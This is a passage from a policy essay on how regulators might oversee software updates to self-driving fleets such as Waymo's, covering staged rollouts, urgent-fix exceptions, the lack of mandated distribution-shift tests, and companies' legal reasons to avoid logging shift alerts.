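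The case for letting companies update freely is weakest for routine releases. If Waymo's August update fixed nothing urgent, a few more weeks of testing or a slower staged rollout would have done little harm. An advance plan suits this kind of release because the company and the regulator can agree on the tests without time pressure. For an urgent fix, it makes more sense to let the operator act and report within days, with an independent check afterwards. Some companies would probably call too many updates urgent, so the regulator would have to check how they use the exception.

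### No required shift test

None of these four sets of rules requires a statistical test for distribution shift. Recall law covers dangerous defects, however the maker finds them. California collects mileage every quarter, so it can calculate police notices per mile but not per encounter with a stopped school bus. The UN rules require continuous monitoring, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that they rely more on safety management and the safety case than on strict tests with pass marks. A medical device maker could specify in its change plan that a shift alert triggers retraining, but it doesn't have to.

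A required test would make it harder for a company to set its threshold so high that it never gets an alert. But one test can't suit every fleet. A test of camera images might have triggered an alert when the school buses returned in August 2025, but not when Waymo's faulty software was installed. For known hazards, regulators would learn more from the number of failures per encounter, calculated separately for each software version.

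Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid shift alerts. Each alert creates a dated record that NHTSA could use to argue that the company should have recognised a defect earlier, even though an alert doesn't prove that a defect exists. A company without a detector has no such record. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring operators to log their alerts and responses, while stating that an alert alone doesn't start the five-day period for filing a recall report.
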